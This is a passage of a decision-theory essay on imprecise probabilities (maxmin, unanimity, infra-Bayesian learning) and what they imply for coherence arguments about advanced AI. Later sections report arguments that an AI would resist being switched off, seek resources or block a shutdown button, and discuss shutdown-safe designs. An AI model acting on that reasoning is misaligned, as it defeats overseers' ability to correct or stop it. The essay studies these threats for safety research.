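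Sally, the agent in Elga's example, could also plan to accept B if she refuses A. Elga replies by comparing the situation in which she has refused A with one in which nobody ever offered it to her. Accepting B would have the same monetary consequences in both situations, and Sally cares only about money. Elga concludes that rationality can't require her to accept B in one situation and leave her free to refuse it in the other. He makes the same objection to a rule that forbids refusing both A and B in sequence but permits each refusal on its own.

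A maxmin agent who thinks ahead can still collect the $5. If she has accepted A, adding B would guarantee $5, while A alone has a lowest expected value of −$5, so she would accept B. If she has refused A, she would also refuse B, which has a lowest expected value of −$7.50, and end with nothing. She therefore accepts A, since that leads to a certain $5. The same reasoning leads her to buy both coin tickets if she knows that both will be offered. Sahlin and Weirich, in *Unsharp sharpness*, likewise defend the maxmin rule against Elga. She can still miss a gain if the second offer is a surprise, though even a Bayesian can regret a choice after a surprise.

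Elga's case is harder for an agent who follows the unanimity rule with Bewley's inertia. She refuses A because it isn't better than nothing under every prior, and then refuses B for the same reason. If she compares whole plans instead, the rule forbids refusing both, since accepting both leaves her $5 better off under every prior. But she must then stick to her plan, and Elga would ask why she should care about plans.

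Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply that Elga's principles of rationality are too strong and that agents with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of choices without following them. Sally's case implicitly relies on one such principle, that only the consequences still open to her bear on what she should do. Roberts (2013), in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence*, argues that the problem disappears if imprecise probabilities are a kind of vagueness. This might help because, for every precise probability in her interval, Sally should accept at least one bet. She therefore definitely should not refuse both, even though it is indeterminate which bet she should accept.

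### Paying not to know

Even an agent who thinks ahead can lose money through ambiguity aversion. Suppose a fair coin decides whether she gets the ticket on heads or the one on tails, and she must accept or refuse before she sees it. Whatever the bias of the mystery coin, she has a 1/2 chance of holding the winning ticket, so the package is worth 0.5 × $1.10 − $0.50 = +$0.05 and she accepts. If she sees the fair coin first, she knows which ticket she would get, values it at −$0.06 and refuses. She would therefore pay up to five cents to avoid seeing the fair coin, even though it gives no information about the mystery coin's bias. If she accepts in advance and then finds that she can still back out, she will want to do so once she sees the fair coin, which makes her preferences dynamically inconsistent.

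Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein (2009) argue that this kind of trouble is general. They say that anyone who treats Ellsberg's choices as rational must also defend behaviour that most economists find absurd, such as avoiding free information or letting irrelevant past costs affect a choice. For example, suppose that in the three-colour urn yellow wins $100 in any case, and the bettor chooses whether red or black wins as well. She plans to choose black, because black or yellow has a known chance of 2/3. Before she chooses, she learns that the ball is not yellow. If she updates each of her priors by Bayes' rule, the chance of red now lies between 1/3 and 1 and the chance of black between 0 and 2/3, so by the maxmin rule she now prefers red.

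Keeping to black is also odd, because her choice would then depend on a prize that she already knows she has not won. If yellow had paid nothing, she would have planned to choose red from the start, even though she would have faced the same choice with the same information after learning that the ball was not yellow. She could instead refuse to hear whether the ball is yellow. If she expects to switch, hearing the news reduces her lowest chance of winning from 2/3 to 1/3, so she would pay up to about $33 to avoid hearing it.

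If she does not foresee her change of mind, she can even suffer a sure loss. Say she starts with bet III, red or yellow, and pays $10 to exchange it for bet IV, black or yellow. If she then learns that the ball is not yellow, she pays another $10 to exchange black for red. She ends up with the payoffs of bet III, minus $10 if the ball is yellow and $20 if it is not. This could not happen if her information stayed fixed, because each exchange would have to raise the lowest expected value of everything she holds. She can protect herself by anticipating how she will choose once she learns whether the ball is yellow.

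Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, finds these difficulties disconcerting but doubts that they are fatal. He suggests that if ambiguity aversion is rational, coping with ambiguity over time may be difficult, and economists may have to get used to that. This is a fair reply to the charge that the behaviour looks strange, but it helps less when the agent can see, before any news arrives, that she would do better if she could bind her later choices.

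### Remedies for dynamic inconsistency

She could make the best plan at the outset and carry it out, which philosophers call resolute choice. This gets her the package worth +$0.05 at the coin and the known chance of 2/3 at the urn, and she has no reason to avoid information. Its defenders point out that people who keep their plans often satisfy their desires better than people who don't. Elga objects that if breaking the plan doesn't bother her and keeping it no longer serves her desires, it is mysterious why she should keep it. The two sides disagree about whether she should judge her conduct by how well the policy served her at the start or by what she can still gain from it.

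Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider (2003) instead restrict the set of priors so that a maxmin agent never wants to depart from her plan. Their condition, rectangularity, applies to news she expects to receive. If she takes the probability of each possible piece of news from one prior in her set, and her beliefs after each piece from any of the others, the resulting distribution must also belong to the set.

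In the mystery coin case, the condition adds a prior on which the mystery coin has a 0.4 chance of heads if the fair coin gives her the heads ticket and a 0.6 chance if it gives her the tails ticket. The package is worth −$0.06 on that prior, so she refuses it both before and after she sees the fair coin. She is now consistent, but only because she allows that the two coins might somehow be linked. She also gives up a package that was worth +$0.05 on every prior in her original set.

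Rectangularity has a more serious drawback in the urn case. If she expects to learn whether the ball is yellow, the chance that it is not yellow ranges from 1/3 to 1, and so does the chance that it is red given that it is not yellow. Rectangularity requires every combination of the two, so the probability of red now ranges from 1/9 to 1, although she knows that exactly 30 of the 90 balls are red. The lowest chance of winning bet IV falls to 0, while that of bet III remains 1/3, so she prefers III to IV and no longer shares the majority's pattern of preferences. If she expects to learn whether the ball is red, her original set of probabilities is already rectangular. The set must therefore depend on the news she expects as well as on her evidence about the urn, which makes it harder to read as a description of that evidence.

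Nehring recommends dropping completeness rather than the sure-thing principle. Under the unanimity rule, an agent who updates each prior separately avoids dynamic inconsistency, because a preference that holds under every prior after each possible piece of news also holds under every prior before the news arrives. In the urn example, the rule ranks neither red nor black above the other, whether or not she knows the ball isn't yellow. But she still has to choose, and a Bayesian can ask why she shouldn't pick one prior and use it.

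Nehring answers with a version of Pascal's wager. Blaise can lead a secular life or follow one of *m* faiths, each with a jealous god, and he has no evidence favouring any god over another. If a god exists, following that god's faith is worth 9, following a rival faith −11, and a secular life −10. If there is no god, any faith is worth −1 and a secular life 0. Blaise could pick a prior that favours one god and follow that god's faith, but he has no better reason to pick that god than any other, so he might as well choose at random. If some god exists, a random choice has an expected utility of −11 + 20/*m*, which is worse than a secular life when there are more than 20 faiths. If there is no god, a random choice is also worse than a secular life. Nehring concludes that Blaise should choose the secular life, because any argument for a particular faith rests on a hope he could equally well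 place in any other.

Nehring calls this robustness, and regards it rather than ambiguity aversion as the rational response to ambiguity. The argument gives an agent a reason not to settle on an arbitrary prior. But whether a choice is robust depends on which alternatives are available, so removing an option that Blaise would not have chosen can change what he should do. Nehring therefore has to reject consistency across menus, which many economists regard as part of rationality.

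### Caution without a new decision rule

Bayesians can also try to explain caution within their own theory. In *Knightian uncertainty*, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares (2014) describes two Bayesian agents that choose as a maxmin agent does. One believes that nature will set the unknown odds after it bets, in whatever way is worst for it. If offered a ticket on heads, it expects the coin to favour tails, and vice versa, so it refuses either ticket alone but buys the pair. The other believes that each possible set of odds is realized in some part of the world, and it cares only about the part where its choice does worst. Soares considers both agents unreasonable, since the first believes in an adversary whatever the evidence and the second ignores most of what happens. He argues that the maxmin rule is unreasonable for the same reasons.

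He also thinks the rule doesn't make an agent cautious. In one of his examples, an agent chooses between drawers A and B without knowing which of two boxes it is facing. Drawer B pays $2 or $10, depending on the box. In the worse box, drawer A has a 99 percent chance of losing $1,000 but still has the higher expected value. The maxmin agent picks A because it acts as if it faces the worse box and maximizes expected value there. This shows that the rule does not protect against ordinary bad luck. Its defenders don't need to claim that it does, since a maxmin agent's utility function can reflect a dislike of large losses, just as a Bayesian's can.

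Another example is more troubling for the rule. A tennis match is over, and the agent thinks its probability that Anabel won should be either 0 or 1, but doesn't know which. Using only those two priors, it would refuse a bet on the player of its choice even at odds of a billion to one in its favour. Defenders can reply that the agent should use a smaller set of priors, or that it should toss a coin to pick the player. But choosing a smaller set requires a judgment that goes beyond the evidence, and an agent that tosses a coin will want to withdraw from the bet as soon as the coin lands.

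Soares would account for caution through an agent's utilities and its beliefs about adversaries. Someone who dreads losing money can assign a large loss a very low utility, and someone who suspects a con artist can lower their probability of winning. A dislike of risk cannot explain most people's choices at Ellsberg's urn, so a Bayesian would have to say that the bettor cares about something besides money, such as how foolish she would feel after losing an ambiguous bet. That may be true of some people, but if redescribing the outcomes can explain every choice that seems to violate expected utility theory, the theory rules out very little.

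Suspicion better explains how people behave. Chen, in *Is Ambiguity Aversion a Preference?*, notes that in typical Ellsberg experiments someone else knows the odds and the subjects do not. When Chen's experiment removed this difference in information but kept the ambiguity, subjects came to prefer the ambiguous bet. Al-Najjar and Weinstein similarly suggest that people learn to avoid unknown odds that others can manipulate, and carry the habit into the laboratory. If so, many of the majority who choose known odds in Ellsberg experiments are following a sensible rule of thumb, and their choices are poor evidence that rational agents avoid ambiguity as such. Suspicion does not explain why someone who trusts the experimenter completely would still prefer the known odds after reflection.

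Soares treats unknown unknowns similarly. An agent that can't think of every possibility should set aside some probability for "something I haven't thought of", expect its estimates to change, and put more effort into finding new hypotheses. It can do all this and still maximize expected utility. His advice is sensible, but expected utility requires a value for each option in every state. Nobody can work out what a factory extension would be worth if something unimagined happens, so the agent has to guess. The maxmin and unanimity rules require the same guess, because they calculate expected utilities over the same list of states.

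## What the objection does to coherence arguments about AI

Many AI safety researchers have expected advanced AI systems to maximize expected utility, whatever their designers intend. Their coherence argument is that agents that violate certain axioms make choices that leave them worse off by their own standards, so capable agents will come to satisfy the axioms. The maxmin rule violates the independence axiom, and the unanimity rule violates completeness. If the argument is sound, an AI that starts with a set of priors will not keep using either rule.

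Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gave an early version of the coherence argument. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis wastes time and energy driving in circles. Competition in markets and evolution creates pressure to fix only the weaknesses that competitors currently exploit, but an AI that can rewrite its own code would look for every weakness and remove those it can fix without using too many resources. In the limit, Omohundro argued, it would have one utility function and one subjective probability distribution. In his example, a chess-playing robot of this kind would resist being switched off because it can't win games while off, and it would take resources from others because having more of them makes almost any goal easier to reach.

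*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (Yudkowsky 2019) extends the argument to risky choices with a version of Allais's puzzle. An agent prefers a certain $1 million to a 90 percent chance of $5 million, but prefers a 45 percent chance of $5 million to a 50 percent chance of $1 million. A coin toss decides whether the agent gets to play, and a switch determines which of the first two options it gets if it does. Before the toss, the agent pays a penny to move the switch to the $5 million option. If it learns that it is still in the game, it pays another penny to move the switch back.

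The argument as a whole runs as follows.

1. An agent that does not act as an expected-utility maximizer will sometimes follow a dominated strategy, one that is worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none.
2. Training, competition and self-modification remove dominated strategies from a sufficiently advanced AI.
3. So a sufficiently advanced AI will act as if it maximizes expected utility.
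4. Agents that maximize expected utility are dangerous for most goals they might have, because they resist shutdown and seek resources.

A defender of the unanimity rule can deny the first premise by arguing that an agent with incomplete preferences need never follow a dominated strategy. A defender of the maxmin rule has to concede more, because a maxmin agent that decides afresh at each step can pay twice to end up where it began. But they can still deny that the agent would become a Bayesian if it stopped making such payments.

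### Incomplete preferences without money pumps

Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, objects that no theorem establishes the first premise. The theorems of Savage and of von Neumann and Morgenstern connect the axioms to expected utility without involving dominated strategies, and Dutch book arguments constrain beliefs rather than preferences. Yudkowsky relies on Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, by which a policy for acting on observations is undominated exactly when it maximizes expected utility under some prior that gives every possible circumstance a positive probability. But the theorem assumes complete and transitive preferences, so it can't show that an agent must have them.

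Defenders of completeness can instead use a money pump, a series of trades that leaves the agent with less than it had at the start. The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested one that applies easily to Ellsberg's urn. A bettor who follows the unanimity rule holds a ticket on red. She has no preference between it and a ticket on black, so she might swap. She also has no preference between the black ticket and a red ticket minus a dollar, so she might swap again, leaving her with her original ticket and a dollar less.

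Her preferences don't require her to make both swaps, and she can avoid doing so by following a policy Thornley suggests, which is never to choose an option she strictly disprefers to one she has already turned down. Once she has given up the red ticket, she keeps the black one rather than take the red one back at a loss. She had no preference between those two options, so the policy doesn't make her act against her preferences. Thornley argues that it never will if her strict preferences are transitive, she knows which trades are coming, and she can predict her own later choices.

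Unlike Bewley's inertia, the policy also stops Sally from refusing both of Elga's bets. If she refuses bet A, she gives up the certain $5 she could have had by accepting both. Refusing B as well would leave her with nothing, and she strictly prefers $5 to nothing, so she accepts B. Elga objects that a refused offer should make no difference to her, but that objection is about what rationality requires. The coherence argument is a prediction about which behaviour will survive in advanced AI, and a policy that prevents this loss would not obviously be removed.

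Sami Petersen proved a stronger result in 2023. His agent compares plans for the whole decision problem, excludes any plan that is worse than another it could have followed earlier, and picks freely among the rest. It never accepts a sure loss or forgoes a sure gain, even when it is uncertain what its actions will cause. Petersen's proofs assume that the agent has precise probabilities and that its preferences are incomplete because it can't weigh some of its values against each other.

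Similar reasoning works for sets of priors. Suppose an agent picks a plan that no other plan beats under every prior, then receives news to which every prior gave a positive probability, and updates each prior separately. If a change to the rest of the plan looked better under every updated prior, a plan that included the change from the start would have been better under every original prior, so the agent would not have picked the plan it did. The agent can therefore carry out its plan without acting against its preferences.

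Critics reply that an agent like this acts as if its preferences were complete once it has settled on a plan. Petersen answers that no complete ranking fits its choices across different problems. Suppose the bettor chooses among red, red plus a dollar, and black. She might take red plus a dollar or black. If she instead chooses among red plus a dollar, black, and black plus a dollar, she might take red plus a dollar or black plus a dollar. For a complete ranking to allow both choices in the first case, it must rank red plus a dollar and black equally. But then she would always take black plus a dollar in the second case.

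This answers the charge that her preferences have become complete, but the critics also worry about what an AI does after it picks a plan. Thornley hopes to use incomplete preferences to design AI systems that do not interfere with their own shutdown buttons. An AI with no preference about whether anyone presses the button might still choose a plan that involves blocking the button, and carry it out efficiently. Petersen agrees that his rule is not enough to prevent this and that the design needs further conditions.

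### Would an AI turn itself into a Bayesian?

In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) doubts that training or self-modification would remove every exploitable preference. Such a preference harms an AI only if events or other agents exploit it. Anyone who wants to cheat an AI can also use threats or better information, which work on expected-utility maximizers too. Removing every such preference would take effort that could go into something more useful, such as understanding the stock market. Bales also points out that many company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences, yet their companies survive fierce competition.

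Despite these considerations, agents may still face some pressure towards expected utility, which Bales expects to be strongest where exploitation is a serious risk. Grace (2021) likewise defends a tendency rather than a certainty in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. Yudkowsky's own position is more cautious than the four-step argument. Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* predicts only that humans will not be able to foresee any large violation of coherence in an advanced AI, and allows that harmless ones might remain.

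But even strong pressure need not lead an agent to adopt a single prior. Suppose a fair coin toss will decide whether a maxmin AI is offered the heads or the tails ticket on the mystery coin, and the AI can rewrite itself before the toss. It wants to accept the package but foresees that it will refuse whichever ticket comes up. It therefore has a reason to rewrite itself so that it carries out the plan it now thinks best.

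The maxmin agent has no reason to go further and adopt a probability of 0.5 for heads. That would make it buy a heads ticket offered on its own, which it currently values at −$0.06. Bales similarly argues that an AI that prefers C to A loses, by its own preferences, if it builds a successor that pays to get A instead of C. More generally, the maxmin agent can already consider any plan a Bayesian would follow in a given problem, so adopting a prior can't lead it to a plan with a higher minimum expected utility than the best one already available.

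### The least favourable prior

A Bayesian can reply that an agent that fixes its plan in advance is already a Bayesian in all but name. The reply relies on the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928. Suppose that there are finitely many states and plans, that the agent can randomize among plans, and that its set of priors *C* is closed and convex, meaning that *C* includes its own boundary and every average of the priors in it. Then

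max over *f* of [min over *p* in *C* of EUₚ(*f*)] = min over *p* in *C* of [max over *f* of EUₚ(*f*)],

where *f* ranges over the plans, including randomized ones. The left side is the lowest expected utility of the best maxmin plan, *f*\*. The right side is the most that any plan can achieve under the prior *p*\* that makes this maximum as low as possible, which statisticians call the least favourable prior. Under *p*\*, the plan *f*\* achieves at least the left side, and no plan achieves more than the right side. Since the two sides are equal, *f*\* maximizes expected utility under *p*\*.

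In any one fixed problem, some Bayesian would choose the same plan as the maxmin agent, but the prior has to change from problem to problem. When offered only the heads ticket, the agent refuses, which a Bayesian would do only with a probability of heads below about 0.455. When offered only the tails ticket, it also refuses, which requires a probability of heads above about 0.545. If it must commit before the fair coin picks the ticket, it accepts, which requires a probability between those two figures. Wald's theorem has the same limitation, because it also matches a prior to a policy for one problem.

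The Bayesian could treat the agent's whole future as a single problem. If the agent knows that it will get the heads or tails ticket with equal chance, it plans to accept, as before. If it has no idea how likely either offer is, accepting whatever comes has a lowest expected value of −$0.06, so it plans to refuse both tickets. A Bayesian would do the same under a prior on which each ticket tends to arrive when the coin favours the opposite side. Someone with that prior suspects the seller, but the maxmin agent may have no such suspicion.

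The objection therefore leaves part of the coherence argument's conclusion intact. An observer can still describe a maxmin agent's plan for its whole future as maximizing expected utility under some prior. But that prior depends on the agent's goals and options as well as its evidence, so the observer can't infer it in one setting and use it to predict what the agent would do in another.

Adopting the least favourable prior could also make the agent worse off by its own standard. In Soares's tennis example, the agent can toss a coin to decide which player to bet on. A Bayesian who gives each player a one-half probability of winning is indifferent between tossing the coin and betting on Anabel outright, but the maxmin agent regards the outright bet as certain to lose in the worst case.

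### Infra-Bayesian learners

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel proposed infra-Bayesianism in 2020 as a theory of learning for agents with sets of priors. They wanted to fix a weakness in Bayesian learning, whose strongest guarantees assume that one of the agent's hypotheses describes its environment correctly. The real world contains the AI itself and other systems at least as complicated, so the AI can't compute a hypothesis that describes everything. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be a set of distributions that agree about part of the world and leave the rest open. The agent chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected utility.

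In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues explain how such an agent updates without becoming dynamically inconsistent. Each member of its set consists of a probability distribution *μ*, a weight *λ* and a constant *b*, which together give a payoff *f* the value *λ* × E(*f*) + *b*, where E is the expectation under *μ*. After an observation, the agent keeps the part of *μ* consistent with it. It adds to *b* the expected payoff from the cases it can now rule out, then rescales the whole set.

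The three-colour urn shows how this works. Yellow wins in any case, and the bettor chooses whether red or black wins as well. Let *x* be the probability of black, so that yellow has a probability of 2/3 − *x*, and count a win as 1. When she learns that the ball is not yellow, she adds 2/3 − *x* to the constant. Before rescaling, which does not affect the ranking, her options are worth:

- black: *x* + (2/3 − *x*) = 2/3 under every prior;
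- red: 1/3 + (2/3 − *x*) = 1 − *x*, which could be as low as 1/3.

She sticks to black, as she planned, but only because the constant still includes a prize she knows she has not won. The update resembles resolute choice in this respect.

Aryal and colleagues also built infra-Bayesian agents and tested them, mostly on repeated choices between two slot-machine arms. An agent with a single distribution in its set matched a Bayesian exactly. In another test, the first arm gave a reward of 1 with probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with probability between 0.4 and 0.8. These probabilities could change at every step for unknown reasons. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulled the second arm, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. It had lower worst-case regret, the shortfall from the best possible policy, than Bayesian agents that were each certain of one extreme pair of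 probabilities. This comparison is weak, and Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also pull the second arm.

In their most informative experiment, one arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent has to learn which is which. In a "risky" world, the better arm also has a trap, an occasional loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent has ordinary probabilities for which arm is better but none for whether the world is risky. The Bayesian agents start with a probability of either 99 or 1 percent that it is risky. Some are greedy, always choosing the arm with the highest expected reward, while others use Thompson sampling, which acts on a hypothesis drawn at random according to its current probability.

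| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian, prior 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Thompson Bayesian, prior 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian, prior 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 99% | Thompson Bayesian, prior 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian, prior 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |
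| 1% | Thompson Bayesian, prior 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did far better than Bayesians that were confidently wrong, no better than a greedy Bayesian that was right about the danger, and much worse than Bayesians in worlds that were nearly all safe. The experiment did not include a Bayesian with a moderate prior. The regrets in risky worlds come in multiples of 9.6, which fits a 1 percent chance of catastrophe on each pull of the trapped arm. If so, a Bayesian that knows which arm is better expects 0.7 − 10*r* from that arm and 0.3 from the other, where *r* is its probability that the world is risky, so it would avoid the trap whenever *r* was above 4 percent. The results therefore favour taking the risky world seriously, which a Bayesian can do with a single prior.

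### Are such agents safer?

Whether a Knightian agent is cautious in the ordinary sense depends on what happens if it does nothing. Suppose an AI's evidence puts the probability of a state *s* between 0.1 and 0.6. Acting yields a utility of 10 in *s* and −2 otherwise, so the expected utility of acting is between −0.8 and 5.2. In the table, the Bayesian gives *s* a probability of 0.35, and the Bewley agent follows the unanimity rule with waiting as its status quo.

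| Payoff of waiting | Expected utility of waiting | Bayesian | Maxmin agent | Bewley agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 in every state | 0 | acts | waits | waits |
| −5 in *s*, 2 otherwise | −2.2 to 1.3 | acts | acts | waits |

In the second case, waiting has the lower worst-case expected utility, so the maxmin agent acts. The Bewley agent still waits, because acting is better under some of its priors and worse under others. If it had already started to act and treated acting as its status quo, it would carry on in both cases. Designers who hoped to make an AI safe in this way would have to decide what its status quo is, which is difficult for a system that is halfway through a task.

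Neither the maxmin rule nor the unanimity rule removes the dangers that Omohundro described. If the chess robot expects, under every prior in its set, to win fewer games once it is switched off, both rules favour resisting, just as expected utility does. Bales points out that we learn little about an AI's danger from calling it an "expected-utility maximizer", because any behaviour fits some choice of probabilities and utilities. How dangerous an AI is depends much more on its goals than on whether it has one prior or many.

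Some proposals for making AI safer through incomplete preferences have little to do with Knightian uncertainty. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, study a robot that helps a human and must learn her utility function from her choices. The robot can act, do nothing or defer to her. They prove that it always stays under her supervision if she is fully rational. If her rationality is limited, it does so only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about what she wants.

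In Benavoli and colleagues' model, the incompleteness comes from the human's values. She can't compare some of the options, and if the robot's designers force her to choose, she may choose differently on different occasions. The robot then concludes that she is less rational than she really is, which can weaken its reason to defer to her. They therefore want the robot to allow for options she can't compare, which it could do even with precise probabilities for everything.

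Their solution to the shutdown problem gives up a different axiom, continuity, by ranking obedience to a shutdown instruction above any amount of success at the task. Bales's discussion of continuity suggests that this has a drawback, because a robot with such a ranking would sacrifice part of its task to avoid even the tiniest chance of disobeying.
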